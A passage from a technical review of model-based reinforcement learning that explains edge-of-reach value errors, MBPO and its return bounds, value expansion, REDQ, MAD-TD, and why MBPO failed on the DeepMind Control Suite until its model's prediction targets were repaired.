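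To test this, Sims and colleagues gave offline methods the true dynamics in place of a learned model and changed nothing else. They used recordings of simulated robots from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which a score of 100 represents expert performance. MOBILE, a leading method, lowers its value targets where its model is uncertain, so it applies no penalty when the model is perfect. With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one Hopper dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on one Walker2d dataset. It lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets, but its score barely changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

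The size of the estimated values is also evidence against model errors as the main cause. Without a penalty, an agent with a learned model estimated values above 10 billion. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size, so true values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The model's rewards averaged less than 5 on the three datasets examined and were close to the real ones.

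A smaller experiment isolated the cause. An agent moved around a plane under the true dynamics, starting from a central square, with rollouts of 10 steps instead of full episodes of 30. It improved at first, then began to head for edge-of-reach states, and finally ignored the rewards. When Sims and colleagues filled in the correct values at those states only, the agent learned the task. Edge-of-reach states made up 0.4% of those it sampled, but their bad targets had been enough to ruin the policy.

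### Which repairs work for which failure

Hallucinated values and edge-of-reach values are both used in targets without being properly learned. In BorderWorld, the problem arises because the model is wrong about where the agent can go, so a perfect model would solve it. The edge-of-reach problem can occur even with a correct model, because it comes from where rollouts start and stop. An agent that still acts in its environment might reach an edge-of-reach state and learn its value, but it can never reach a hallucinated state.

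Zhao and colleagues address this by checking whether the agent can reach a predicted state before using it. They train a separate network, the evaluator, to estimate how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. After each real step from s to s′, the estimate for a target g moves toward one plus the estimate from s′, which is set to zero if the agent has arrived at g and to infinity if the episode has ended elsewhere. For a target that the agent can never reach, the estimate keeps rising. The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps. A one-step Dyna agent skips the update if the probability of arriving in exactly one step is close to zero.

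An evaluator trained only on states from real episodes would never learn to recognize hallucinated states, so about a quarter of the evaluator's training targets come from the world model. Another quarter come from other episodes, which helps it recognize states that are real but out of reach. In the sword-and-shield game, Zhao and colleagues found that a Dyna agent with the evaluator learned more accurate values and performed significantly better than one without it. The evaluator would not help with edge-of-reach states, though, because the agent can reach them.

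For states at the edge of reach, Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which trains several critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The critics' estimates differ most where they have no training data, as with an ensemble of models, so the minimum is especially low at the edge of reach. With perfect dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets, and with learned models it roughly matched the best existing methods. Taking the minimum should also lower some hallucinated values, but not if all the critics start from the same optimistic value, as they would in BorderWorld.

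Sims and colleagues argue that earlier methods addressed the edge-of-reach problem by accident, because a model is usually less certain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. On three datasets, one such method's uncertainty penalty correlated modestly with the disagreement among RAVL's critics (0.27 to 0.49). They also note that learned models are unusually accurate on this benchmark. Elsewhere, an agent may need protection from model errors as well as from the edge-of-reach problem.

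Longer rollouts also reduce the problem by giving the final value less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. But longer rollouts are more exposed to model errors, a tradeoff that *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lets rollouts continue until the model's uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, which often allows hundreds of steps. The resulting agent averaged 80.1 on twelve D4RL datasets. When the limit was lowered to the 90th percentile of uncertainty, rollouts were shorter, value estimates became far too high, and the average fell to 22.5.

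Long rollouts worked less well with narrow data. The method was among the best on only three of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered few situations. Adding a penalty for uncertainty raised its score on one of these datasets from 54.2 to 105.8, so longer rollouts don't always remove the need for caution about the model.

An agent can also plan without predicting next states. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) give the agent a small set of subgoals, such as the doorways between four rooms. For each nearby subgoal, the model predicts only the discounted reward on the way there and the discounted probability of arriving. The agent computes the subgoals' values from these predictions and uses those values to give an ordinary learner extra rewards for progress. In the four-room maze, the learner found the best route much faster with this planning than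 without it.

The model never outputs a state, so it can't produce one that cannot occur. The two numbers it outputs can still be wrong. These errors may slow learning, but they don't change which policy is optimal, because of the form in which Lo and colleagues add the extra rewards. Someone has to choose the subgoals in advance, and very poor choices made learning worse.

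## Short simulated rollouts from real states

An agent can limit both compounding error and impossible states by running its model for only a few steps at a time from states it has visited. However, its updates then depend more on the estimated value of the state where each rollout stops. After earlier attempts to combine Dyna with neural networks had mixed results, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), published in 2019, used short rollouts successfully on simulated robots and became the usual starting point for later Dyna-style methods.

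### A neural model that canceled the benefit

*Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) extended Dyna-Q from mazes to simulated robot arms. The agent ran its model for 5 or 10 steps from states on its real trajectories, choosing actions with its current policy, and stored the results in a second buffer for Q-learning. These rollouts greatly sped up learning when the model was the true dynamics, but gave no benefit when it was a neural network.

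Gu and colleagues attribute the problem to the amount of data the network needed. A robot may only have to close its fingers at the right moment to grasp an object, but a model of the grasp has to represent friction and contact. The agent could therefore learn a good policy before it had enough data to learn a good model.

Much simpler models worked better. Gu and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each time step of the task, and refitted these models every five episodes using only the latest five. The models were accurate only near the robot's recent trajectories, but short rollouts stayed close to those. The agent then needed two to five times less real data than the same learner without a model. The method requires every episode to start from nearly the same state, so that a given time step corresponds to roughly the same situation in each episode. On a gripper task, Gu and colleagues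 also stopped using simulated data after 130 episodes, because Q-learning often diverged otherwise. The score dipped briefly and then recovered.

They also tried using a planner to guide the real robot along good trajectories, which were then stored for replay. This helped little, even when the planner used the true dynamics, because Q-learning also needs examples of bad actions to learn which actions are better. Simulated rollouts can supply those examples without damaging a robot.

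### Using the model to improve value targets

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, kept the neural network but trusted it only to a fixed depth. Their method, model-based value expansion, gives the critic this target after H simulated steps from a real state s₀ under the current policy:

V_H(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

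If the model is accurate, the target's only error is the critic's error at s_H, multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, that factor is 0.90, so the target has about 10% less error than the critic's estimate at s₀, assuming the critic is equally accurate at both states. The critic is often less accurate at s_H, because it was trained on states from the replay buffer, while s_H comes from following the current policy.

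Feinberg and colleagues therefore also trained the critic on the intermediate simulated states. In a three-step rollout, the target for s₀ uses three predicted rewards, the target for s₁ uses two and the target for s₂ uses one. Each target also includes the value of s₃. They tested this "TD-k trick" on a simulated cheetah, using the true simulator as the model. Without the trick, rollouts beyond a certain length hurt learning even though the predictions were perfect. With it, longer rollouts kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The last state still gets no update, like the edge-of-reach states that Sims and colleagues later described.

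With learned models, the method beat both the actor-critic learner it was built on and a version that stored simulated transitions in a buffer. Feinberg and colleagues argue that stored simulations go stale because they contain actions the policy no longer chooses. Their method discards simulated states after each batch. They simulated 10 steps for the cheetah and a swimming robot but only 3 for a walking robot, whose dynamics the same type of network predicted poorly.

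Stochastic ensemble value expansion (STEVE) removes the need to choose a single rollout length for each task. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018) trained four transition models, four reward models and four value functions. Every combination of the three gives a candidate target, so there are 64 candidates for each rollout length. STEVE averages the candidates at each length, then weights each average in inverse proportion to the candidates' variance. For example, if the variances at zero, one and two steps are 4, 1 and 5, the weights are 0.17, 0.69 and 0.14.

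Buckman and colleagues compared fixed-length value expansion with STEVE on a chain of 100 states, using a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. Fixed-length expansion diverged, while STEVE found the correct values in half as many updates as ordinary temporal-difference learning. However, STEVE ignores any error that all the networks share, because Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate it.

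STEVE also learned much faster than its baselines on several simulated robots, including a humanoid on which the baselines learned little. But on the humanoid it gave the model little weight almost from the start, so some of the gain may have come from averaging several value functions, which does not require a model.

Better models would probably not help value expansion much. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) compared learned models with the true simulator on five control tasks, using rollouts of up to 30 steps. The simulator gave only a slight advantage at the same rollout length, and with either one, rollouts longer than five steps rarely improved the critic's targets. Retrace, which builds multi-step targets from stored real trajectories and gives less weight to actions the current policy would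 be unlikely to take, did about as well with almost no extra computation.

### MBPO line by line

MBPO returned to Dyna's original approach of training the agent directly on simulated transitions. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, give the algorithm in ten lines, which amount to this:

```
start with a policy, a model, an empty real buffer
and an empty model buffer

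for every epoch of 1,000 real steps:
    train the model on the real buffer
    for every real step:
        act with the policy, add the transition to the real buffer
        400 times:
            s = a random state from the real buffer
            run the model for k steps from s with the current policy
            add the simulated transitions to the model buffer
        20 to 40 times:
            update the policy and critics from the model buffer
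```

The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks like those in PETS. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the reward and for every component of the next state, so it can represent noise in the environment.

MBPO uses the ensemble to generate data rather than to score plans, and it picks one of the seven networks at random for each simulated step. If an action looks good only because of one network's mistake, the mistake appears about one in seven times the action is simulated, so the policy gains less by exploiting it. Random selection does not protect against errors that all seven networks share. Unlike MACURA, MBPO does not check how much the networks disagree.

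This is a branched rollout because it starts from s, a stored real state. Several earlier methods started their rollouts at the beginning of the task, so they needed nearly 1,000 predictions in a row to simulate the end of a 1,000-step task. Some were tested only on shortened tasks. A branched rollout can start at any stage the agent has reached, so its length does not depend on the length of the task.

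Janner and colleagues point out that Dyna is the special case with rollouts of length k = 1. Unlike Sutton's basic Dyna-Q, MBPO simulates the action its current policy would choose, even if the agent has never tried it in that state. For every real transition, the model generates 400 simulated ones when k = 1 and 6,000 when k = 15.

The final line updates Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, so that it continues to explore. SAC normally makes one update per real step, while MBPO makes 20 to 40. Frauenknecht and colleagues give two reasons why the simulated data helps. Value learning becomes unstable after too many updates on the same few real transitions, and the model adds simulated ones. These also show the results of the current policy's actions, whereas much of the real data comes from older policies.

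### What the return bounds guarantee

Janner and colleagues derived MBPO from bounds on how much worse a policy can do in the real environment than in the model. The first applies to full rollouts without branching:

real return ≥ model return − C

C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The model error ε_m and the policy shift ε_π are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. ε_m compares the model's predictions with the real outcomes, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. ε_π compares the new policy's actions with the old one's, in the state where they differ most. If a policy improves by more than C in the model, it is certain to improve in the real environment.

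Suppose that γ is 0.99, the model error is 0.01 and the policy has not changed. After t steps, the simulated and real state distributions then differ by at most 0.01t. A difference of d can change the expected reward at that step by up to 2d times r_max. Adding up the discounted differences gives

C = 2 × 0.01 × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) × r_max = 2 × 0.01 × 9,900 × r_max = 198 r_max

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is r_max / (1 − γ) = 100 r_max, and the smallest is −100 r_max. If a policy earned the largest return in the model, the bound would guarantee a real return of only at least −98 r_max, a penalty of 198 r_max. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of the largest return would require a model error of about 0.0005.

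Part of the problem is that 0.01t exceeds 1 after 100 steps, while a total variation distance is at most 1. Capping 0.01t at 1 would reduce the penalty to about 126 r_max, which is still more than the largest return.

The second bound covers branched rollouts and assumes that the model's error grows with the policy shift. Each simulated step adds at least 2ε_π / (1 − γ) to the bound's model-error term and reduces the other error terms by at most ε_π / (1 − γ). The bound is therefore always best at a rollout length of k = 0, which means not using the model, even if the model makes no errors on the old policy's data.

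### Why the theory does not set the rollout length

Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because a model trained on enough data can also predict well for a somewhat different policy. Their refined bound uses the model's error under the new policy, written ε′ here. After combining two of its terms, the penalty is

2 r_max [ γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε′ / (1 − γ) ]

The ε_π term accounts for starting rollouts from states the old policy reached, and it shrinks the longer the new policy has been choosing actions. The ε′ term accounts for the model's errors and grows with every simulated step.

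Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps reduces the policy shift (ε_π) term by γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) and raises the term for model error under the new policy (ε′) by ε′ / (1 − γ). The extra step is worthwhile as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε′. For the first step γ^k is 1, so the best k is positive exactly when ε′ is smaller than ε_π. In that case, the best k is ln(ε′ / ε_π) / ln γ, rounded up to a whole number. For example, if γ = 0.99 and ε′ is half of ε_π, this is 0.693 / 0.01005 = 68.97, so k = 69.

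| Model error as a share of policy shift | Best k at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 69 |
| 10% | 230 |

Even with the best rollout length k, the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything about the policy's real return. With a policy shift of 0.02 and a model error of 0.01, using 69 model steps instead of none lowers the penalty from 400 r_max to 338 r_max, but the largest possible return is only 100 r_max. The bound is therefore uninformative at every k in this example, and there is little reason to expect the agent to learn best at the k that minimizes the penalty.

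The agent also does not know ε′, because measuring it would take real data from the new policy. Janner and colleagues suggest estimating it as ε_m + cε_π, where c is the rate at which model error grows as the policy changes. Under this estimate, the model is worth using if ε_m is less than (1 − c)ε_π. They tested trained models on new policies without retraining the models, and found that prediction loss grew more slowly with policy change when the models had more training data. This supports using the model, but the formula uses total variation distance rather than prediction loss, so the results do not give a value for c.

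Total variation distance is also a poor measure of model error for robots. In a deterministic environment, a model that predicts a leg's position one millimeter off puts all its probability on the wrong state. The distance is then 1, the same as if the model had predicted that the robot was upside down. Both errors count equally in the bound, although the small one may have almost no effect on the policy.

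Janner and colleagues therefore tuned the rollout length k by hand, although the theory motivated short rollouts in general. They kept k at 1 throughout training for three of their six tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, k rose from 1 to 15 between epochs 20 and 100. For Ant, which has four legs, it rose to 25 over the same period, and for Humanoid it reached 25 only at epoch 300.

### Results in 2019

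On the MuJoCo tasks, MBPO learned much faster than the leading methods of its time and performed about as well in the end as the best model-free ones. On Ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time movement and the two-legged Walker2d from 40 minutes. Janner and colleagues ran each method five times on the full 1,000-step tasks.

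"When to Trust Your Model" compares rollout lengths on Hopper. Gradually increasing the rollout length k during training worked best, but keeping k at 1 preserved much of the advantage over SAC and was surprisingly hard to beat. The model still predicted reasonably well over 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length worked less well than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

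The Hopper policy earned similar returns in the model and in the real environment, so it was not exploiting the model's errors. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. This is evidence against model exploitation on these tasks, at least with rollouts this short.

Rollouts with k = 1 worked surprisingly well, given that single steps from a perfect model barely beat extra updates on real data in the Atari experiments of Holland and colleagues. One difference is that extra updates helped SAC much less. On Hopper, Janner and colleagues gave SAC as many updates per step as MBPO but no simulated data, and it learned only slightly faster than usual. They concluded that the model was necessary, but SAC might also have needed a better way to handle so many updates.

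### Matching MBPO without a model

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced REDQ, which makes 20 updates per real step, like MBPO, but uses only real transitions. It trains ten Q functions on the same targets. For each target, it picks two of the ten at random and uses the lower estimate.

Taking the lower of two value estimates counteracts overestimation. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent with one estimate per action picks the higher of the two, which is +1 three times out of four, so its average target is 0.5 instead of 0. If it first takes the lower of two independent estimates for each action, the average target is −0.125. With the lowest of three estimates per action, it would be −0.53.

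SAC already takes the lower of two estimates, but with 20 updates per step its errors varied widely between states and between runs. REDQ's errors were small and nearly the same everywhere. An error that is the same for every action does not change which action looks best. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified tabular version, that the average error after an update depends on how many estimates enter the minimum, not on the ensemble's size. The agent can therefore use a larger ensemble to reduce random variation without making its estimates more pessimistic.

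Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with MBPO on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with five runs of each. On average, REDQ scored 1.4 times as much as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. REDQ had 26% to 70% as many parameters as MBPO, which took about 75% longer to run. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2021, notes that training REDQ's ten Q functions still takes a lot of computation and looks for ways to use fewer.

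MBPO had learned these four tasks from little real experience, but REDQ's results showed that doing so did not require a model. The retuned Rainbow agent's results had posed a similar challenge to SimPLe on Atari.

### Stabilizing learning with a small share of simulated data

MAD-TD (Model-Augmented Data for Temporal Difference learning; Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a much smaller role. The paper argues that learning with many updates per step fails largely because of actions the agent has never tried. When the agent replays a real transition from s to s′, the target contains the value of the action that the current policy would choose in s′. An older policy may have chosen a different action there, in which case no replayed transition directly corrects that value.

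One study measured errors in a critic's value estimates on a simulated dog learning to walk, one of the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite benchmark. It trained TD3, an actor-critic method that uses the lower of two value estimates, and set aside 5% of the real transitions during training. It then returned the simulator to those states, took the current policy's action instead of the recorded one, and measured the critic's error. The error was higher on the transitions set aside than on the training data, and higher again for the current policy's actions. Overestimation also increased as the number of updates per real step rose from 1 to 8 and then 16.

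MAD-TD replaces 5% of each training batch, about 26 of 512 transitions, with simulated ones. It generates each one by starting from a stored real state, taking the current policy's action and running the model for one step. Like the critic, the model makes errors on untried actions. Voelcker and colleagues expect the model's errors to do less harm, because policy training constantly searches for actions that the critic overestimates, and the model's errors do not depend on that search.

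Without simulated data, performance on the dog tasks stalled or fell as the number of updates increased, but with 5% simulated data it held steady or improved. When the model simulated random actions instead of the policy's, the benefit largely disappeared, which supports the explanation that the critic needed data on the policy's own actions. SynthER, a method that generates extra data resembling the replay buffer, learned almost nothing on most of the dog and humanoid tasks. That comparison is less direct because SynthER also differs from MAD-TD in other ways.

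Shrinking the model's networks steadily reduced performance, although even 64 hidden units gave some benefit. Raising the share of simulated data much above 5% brought little further gain, and very high shares made performance worse, probably because the policy began to exploit the model's errors. MBPO relies far more heavily on simulated data. Its published algorithm updates the policy only on data from the model buffer, though Chen and colleagues describe it as training on a mixture of real and simulated data.

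MAD-TD's final scores on the dog and humanoid tasks matched or exceeded those of TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model at decision time, and BRO, a model-free method designed for many updates. BRO performed poorly without periodic resets of its networks, while MAD-TD gained little from resets. In these comparisons, MAD-TD also used its model to improve its choice of action at decision time, so the scores reflect more than the effect of simulated training data. Voelcker and colleagues turned this planning off in the tests with different numbers of updates, which therefore isolate that effect.

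These results show that a model can supply useful data that replay lacks, even in single-step rollouts. They do not show that a model is better than REDQ's ensemble, since the main comparisons did not include REDQ. The benefit also depended on the task. MAD-TD did worse than BRO on some simpler tasks, and once learning was stable, making more updates helped little except when the dog had to run. MAD-TD simulates new actions only in states that earlier policies reached, so it cannot correct values in states that only the new policy would reach.

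## Why the same method failed on a second benchmark

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that its good results there did not carry over to the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), which includes the simulated dog that MAD-TD trained. MBPO matched or beat SAC, the model-free learner inside it, on six Gym tasks, but it generally did worse than SAC across 15 DMC tasks and never improved on a random policy in several of them. This is surprising because the two benchmarks have similar robots and use the same physics engine, MuJoCo.

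The two researchers first concluded that the gap was fundamental. In October 2025 they traced much of it to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

### From one robot to fifteen tasks

The problem first appeared with a single robot, the one-legged Hopper. In Gym, the Hopper earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques, and the episode ends if it falls. The DMC version has one more joint, and its reward always lies between 0 and 1. A fall earns 0 but does not end the episode, so a bad policy can spend most of its 1,000 steps on the ground with no reward to learn from.

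In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested MBPO and Aligned Latent Models (ALM) on the Gym and DMC versions of Hopper. ALM compresses observations into an internal representation and trains its policy on rollouts in that representation. Both methods matched or beat SAC in Gym and earned no reward in DMC. When the researchers stopped Gym from ending episodes after a fall, MBPO struggled there too, but ALM did about as well as before. The rule about falls may therefore be part of MBPO's problem, but it does not explain ALM's. TD-MPC2 does well on the DMC Hopper, so methods with learned models can succeed at the task.

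Barkley and Fridovich-Keil extended the comparison to many more tasks. By late 2024, only two earlier studies had reported running MBPO on DMC, and computing time may be one reason. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that six runs on each of six DMC tasks would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor with the original program. Their version took about four days. It used one-step rollouts and training batches with 95% simulated data, with the same settings on both benchmarks. It learned as efficiently as the original in Gym, so a faulty copy of MBPO probably doesn't explain the DMC results.

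MBPO learned as fast as SAC on some DMC tasks and more slowly on others. The 2024 paper reports six tasks on which MBPO made no progress, and the 2025 follow-up reports seven: standing, walking and running with a humanoid; walking and running with a four-legged robot; and standing and hopping with the Hopper. The added task appears to be humanoid running.

ALM also made no progress on the six tasks, but its policy learned well when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained it on real transitions instead of simulated ones. MBPO explores using SAC, which rewards random actions, while ALM adds noise to a deterministic policy, so the failure does not depend on SAC's way of exploring. However, MBPO did fairly well on the two-legged walker in DMC, where ALM failed.

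### Testing the suspects

An inaccurate model was the obvious possible cause. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured each model's percentage error on transitions from the replay buffer, the data it trained on. In all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. In the DMC tasks where MBPO failed, it settled above 100% for the Hopper and above 25% for the others. Compounding error can't explain the failures, because the rollouts were only one step long. But some of the DMC errors were not much larger than those in Gym, so it was unclear whether they were large enough to prevent learning.

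One experiment varied the share of simulated data in each batch. At 0% the agent is SAC, and at 95% it is standard MBPO. On hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, scores fell as the share rose. On humanoid-stand, the agent made no visible progress with even a small share. MAD-TD benefited from 5% simulated data on hard tasks from the same benchmark, so the problem was probably the quality of MBPO's simulated data rather than the mixing of real and simulated data.

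The researchers also tried tuning the method on the same two tasks, but none of the 174 combinations of settings they tested in 441 runs worked consistently. They varied the size and learning rate of the model's networks, how often they retrained the model and how many transitions it generated. The best run on hopper-stand briefly scored 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps.

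The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. They modified DMC so that it could start from any stored state, took the current policy's action, and recorded the true outcome. This perfect model let MBPO learn in tasks where it had failed completely. But in at least three of the six tasks tested, MBPO did not consistently learn faster than SAC. On the Hopper it did worse. In Gym, by contrast, MBPO had matched or beaten SAC on every task, even though its learned model made mistakes.

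In most of the failing tasks, MBPO's critic estimated values far below SAC's, or close to zero. On the four-legged robot, its estimates were too high. The severe underestimation almost disappeared with the perfect model, which suggests that the learned model caused it. Adding layer normalization to the critic did not fix the estimates. Layer normalization limits the size of the critic's outputs but does not correct the data, so it would not help if the critic was fitting wrong targets.

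The last possible cause was loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training on changing data. MBPO makes 20 updates per real step, which can speed up this decline. Resetting the model's weights every 20,000 steps changed nothing. Resetting the actor and critic instead let MBPO learn both four-legged tasks, where it beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin, and make some progress on humanoid-walk. It still failed on the other three tasks. SAC with the same resets then beat MBPO with resets on most tasks, so the resets had restored some of the agent's ability to learn but had not made the simulated data useful.

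Barkley and Fridovich-Keil asked whether the performance gaps were fundamental or whether modern techniques could remove them. They answered, "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot." They limited this conclusion to a subclass of Dyna-style methods, because DreamerV3, which trains its policy on rollouts in a latent model, performs very well on DMC.

### Rewards that the model did not learn

None of these tests changed what MBPO's networks learn to predict. Each network outputs the change in every component of the state together with the reward, and a single loss covers them all. This causes trouble when the components have very different sizes.

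If a joint's velocity typically changes by 10 between steps and the reward is about 0.1, a 10% error is 1 for the velocity and 0.01 for the reward. The loss squares these errors, so the velocity error counts 10,000 times as much, and the network's shared layers adapt mainly to the velocity. MBPO's loss also divides each squared error by a predicted variance, which could in principle restore the balance, but in the failing DMC tasks the networks' reward predictions still collapsed toward zero.

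The critic then learns from these predictions. If a policy earns 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.99, its true value is 50. Suppose 95% of the training transitions have a predicted reward of 0 and the other 5% have the true reward of 0.5. If both kinds cover the same states, the average reward in the critic's targets is 0.025, and its estimate settles near 2.5. The critic then gives good and bad actions similarly low values, which provides little signal for improving the policy. SAC's bonus for random actions probably makes this worse, because the bonus does not shrink with the rewards.

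This explains the near-zero values in the earlier experiments and why they disappeared when the simulator supplied true rewards. It also suggests why the problem went unnoticed in Gym, where rewards are not restricted to the range from 0 to 1 and so are less likely to be tiny compared with the changes in state.

### Next states with too much variance

The second fault comes from predicting the change s′ − s and adding it to the current state. Many models do this because a robot's state usually changes little from one step to the next, so a network that has learned nothing and predicts no change is already roughly right.

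On humanoid-stand, this format inflated the networks' predicted variance. MBPO samples each simulated state from a distribution with the predicted mean and variance, so too large a variance produces bad transitions even when the mean is correct. If a joint's next velocity will be 2.0, a network with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 will usually produce a value between 1.9 and 2.1. With a standard deviation of 1, it will often produce values as far off as 1 or 3.

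In theory, predicting the next state s′ or the change s′ − s should give the same variance, because the current state s is known. The extra variance must therefore have come from how the networks fitted the data rather than from randomness in the robot. The choice of prediction target may have mattered less in Gym because its shorter time steps keep the changes in state small.

Noisy predictions could also explain why the critic's values were too high on the four-legged robot. The predictions may combine joint positions and speeds that the real robot never reaches, which would produce hallucinated values like those that Jafferjee and colleagues described.

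### Two repairs that work only together

The two researchers made one change for each fault:

- Target normalization subtracts the mean from each quantity the model has to predict and divides by its standard deviation, with separate statistics for next states and rewards. MBPO already did this for the model's inputs. The agent recomputes the statistics from the replay buffer before each round of model training, and converts the predictions back to their original scale before using them.
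- Direct next-state prediction trains the model to output s′ itself instead of the change from s.

In the velocity example, suppose the velocity target has a standard deviation of 10 and the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. A velocity error of 1 and a reward error of 0.01 both become 0.1 after normalization, so they count equally in the loss.

They then tested every combination of the two changes on the seven failing tasks, with three runs of each.

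| | Original targets | Normalized targets |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts the change in state | Near-random scores | Small gains, scores still low |
| Model predicts the next state | Near-random scores | Strong, stable learning in five of seven tasks |

Neither change is enough by itself. Normalization gives the agent usable rewards but leaves it with unreliable next states. With only direct prediction, the next states improve, but the predicted rewards are still close to zero, so the critic has almost no reward signal to pass back.

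With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both four-legged ones. It also matched the original MBPO on the six Gym tasks. Widening the model's layers from 200 to 400 units improved the humanoid results further. Earlier tuning on humanoid-stand had tried layers of 400 and 800 units with no benefit, so the extra capacity helped only after the targets were corrected.

The Hopper still failed at standing and hopping, even though its predicted rewards no longer collapsed and the variance had fallen. One cause is a sensor in its foot that measures contact force. The reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, but the model predicts a bell curve for each component of its prediction. If the foot might or might not land, the curve has to cover both outcomes, and its center lies at a force that occurs in neither. Without this reading in the observations, the repaired MBPO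 matched SAC on hopper-stand but still fell short on hopper-hop. Removing a sensor also changes the task, so this result does more to locate the problem than to solve it.

### Why filtering the data did not help

One alternative to retraining the model on different targets, and perhaps a simpler one, is to discard its uncertain predictions. M2AC and MACURA both do this, measuring uncertainty by how much the model's networks disagree. The two researchers tested both filters with one-step rollouts on the tasks where MBPO had collapsed. M2AC kept the five least uncertain of every ten simulated transitions and subtracted a small penalty from their rewards. MACURA rejected every transition above its uncertainty threshold, so it could discard a whole batch.

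Neither filter restored learning with the original model, but both methods recovered after the researchers made the two repairs to the model without changing the filters.

The type of error probably explains this. The networks all trained on the same unbalanced loss, so they could agree on rewards close to zero. MACURA's test, as applied here, compares only predicted next states, so it would not detect a wrong reward even if the networks disagreed about it. M2AC's penalty lowers rewards that are already too low.

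The researchers did not tune either filter exhaustively. Restricting MACURA to one step also removed its main function, deciding when to stop a longer rollout. But one-step predictions were already harmful in these tasks, and a longer rollout would not have improved the first step.

### What the diagnosis leaves unexplained

For five of the seven tasks, the 2025 results overturn the claim that the gap was fundamental. MBPO failed on those tasks because of how its model represented its targets, and simulated data became an advantage once that changed. None of the 441 tuning runs varied the targets, so they did not rule out this simple cause, although they had seemed to. There is less evidence for DMC as a whole, because the repair was tested mainly on the seven tasks where MBPO failed completely, not on those where it only learned more slowly than SAC.

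In MBPO, large state errors dominated the training of shared layers at the expense of reward prediction. This cannot explain ALM's failure, because ALM uses separate networks to predict its internal representation and the rewards.

The diagnosis doesn't explain the perfect-model result either. A simulator has neither of the two faults, since it returns the correct reward and next state, yet MBPO with the simulator did not consistently beat SAC. One plausible reason is that single simulated steps from stored states add little, as Holland and colleagues found on Atari with a perfect copy of the game. The strength of the simulator result as evidence depends on how many updates SAC made. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil write that SAC made one update per real step, but their table of settings lists 20 for both methods. If both made 20, the comparison isolates the effect of the simulated data. If SAC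 made only one, the result is worse for MBPO, which failed to consistently beat it even with a perfect model and 20 times as many updates.

The Hopper result is the hardest to explain. The contact sensor accounts for some of the learned model's difficulty, but MBPO still did worse than SAC when the learned model was replaced with the simulator, which predicts contact exactly. Something other than prediction error must therefore be limiting MBPO's performance on this robot, and neither round of experiments identified it.

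## Training policies inside latent and video world models

DreamerV3 succeeded on the benchmark where MBPO failed. It can work from camera images, and its model predicts a compressed internal state instead of the observations. Dreamer 4 extended the approach to a model that generates video, and robotics researchers now train policies for real robots in similar models.

### What a latent state keeps

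A model that predicts raw images, as SimPLe did for Atari, has to generate every pixel of every frame. A color image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them may describe sky or grass that has no effect on the task. A ball that covers four pixels may decide the game but contributes almost nothing to the average pixel error.

A single image also does not fully describe the situation. Talvitie's Shooter model could not predict which way a bullseye would move because it received only one frame at a time.

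A latent state is a compressed internal representation in which the model makes its predictions. Ideally it keeps whatever affects later observations and rewards, such as where objects are, how they are moving and what the agent saw earlier. The model can then predict each latent state from the previous one without generating images in between.

### How DreamerV3 learns its model

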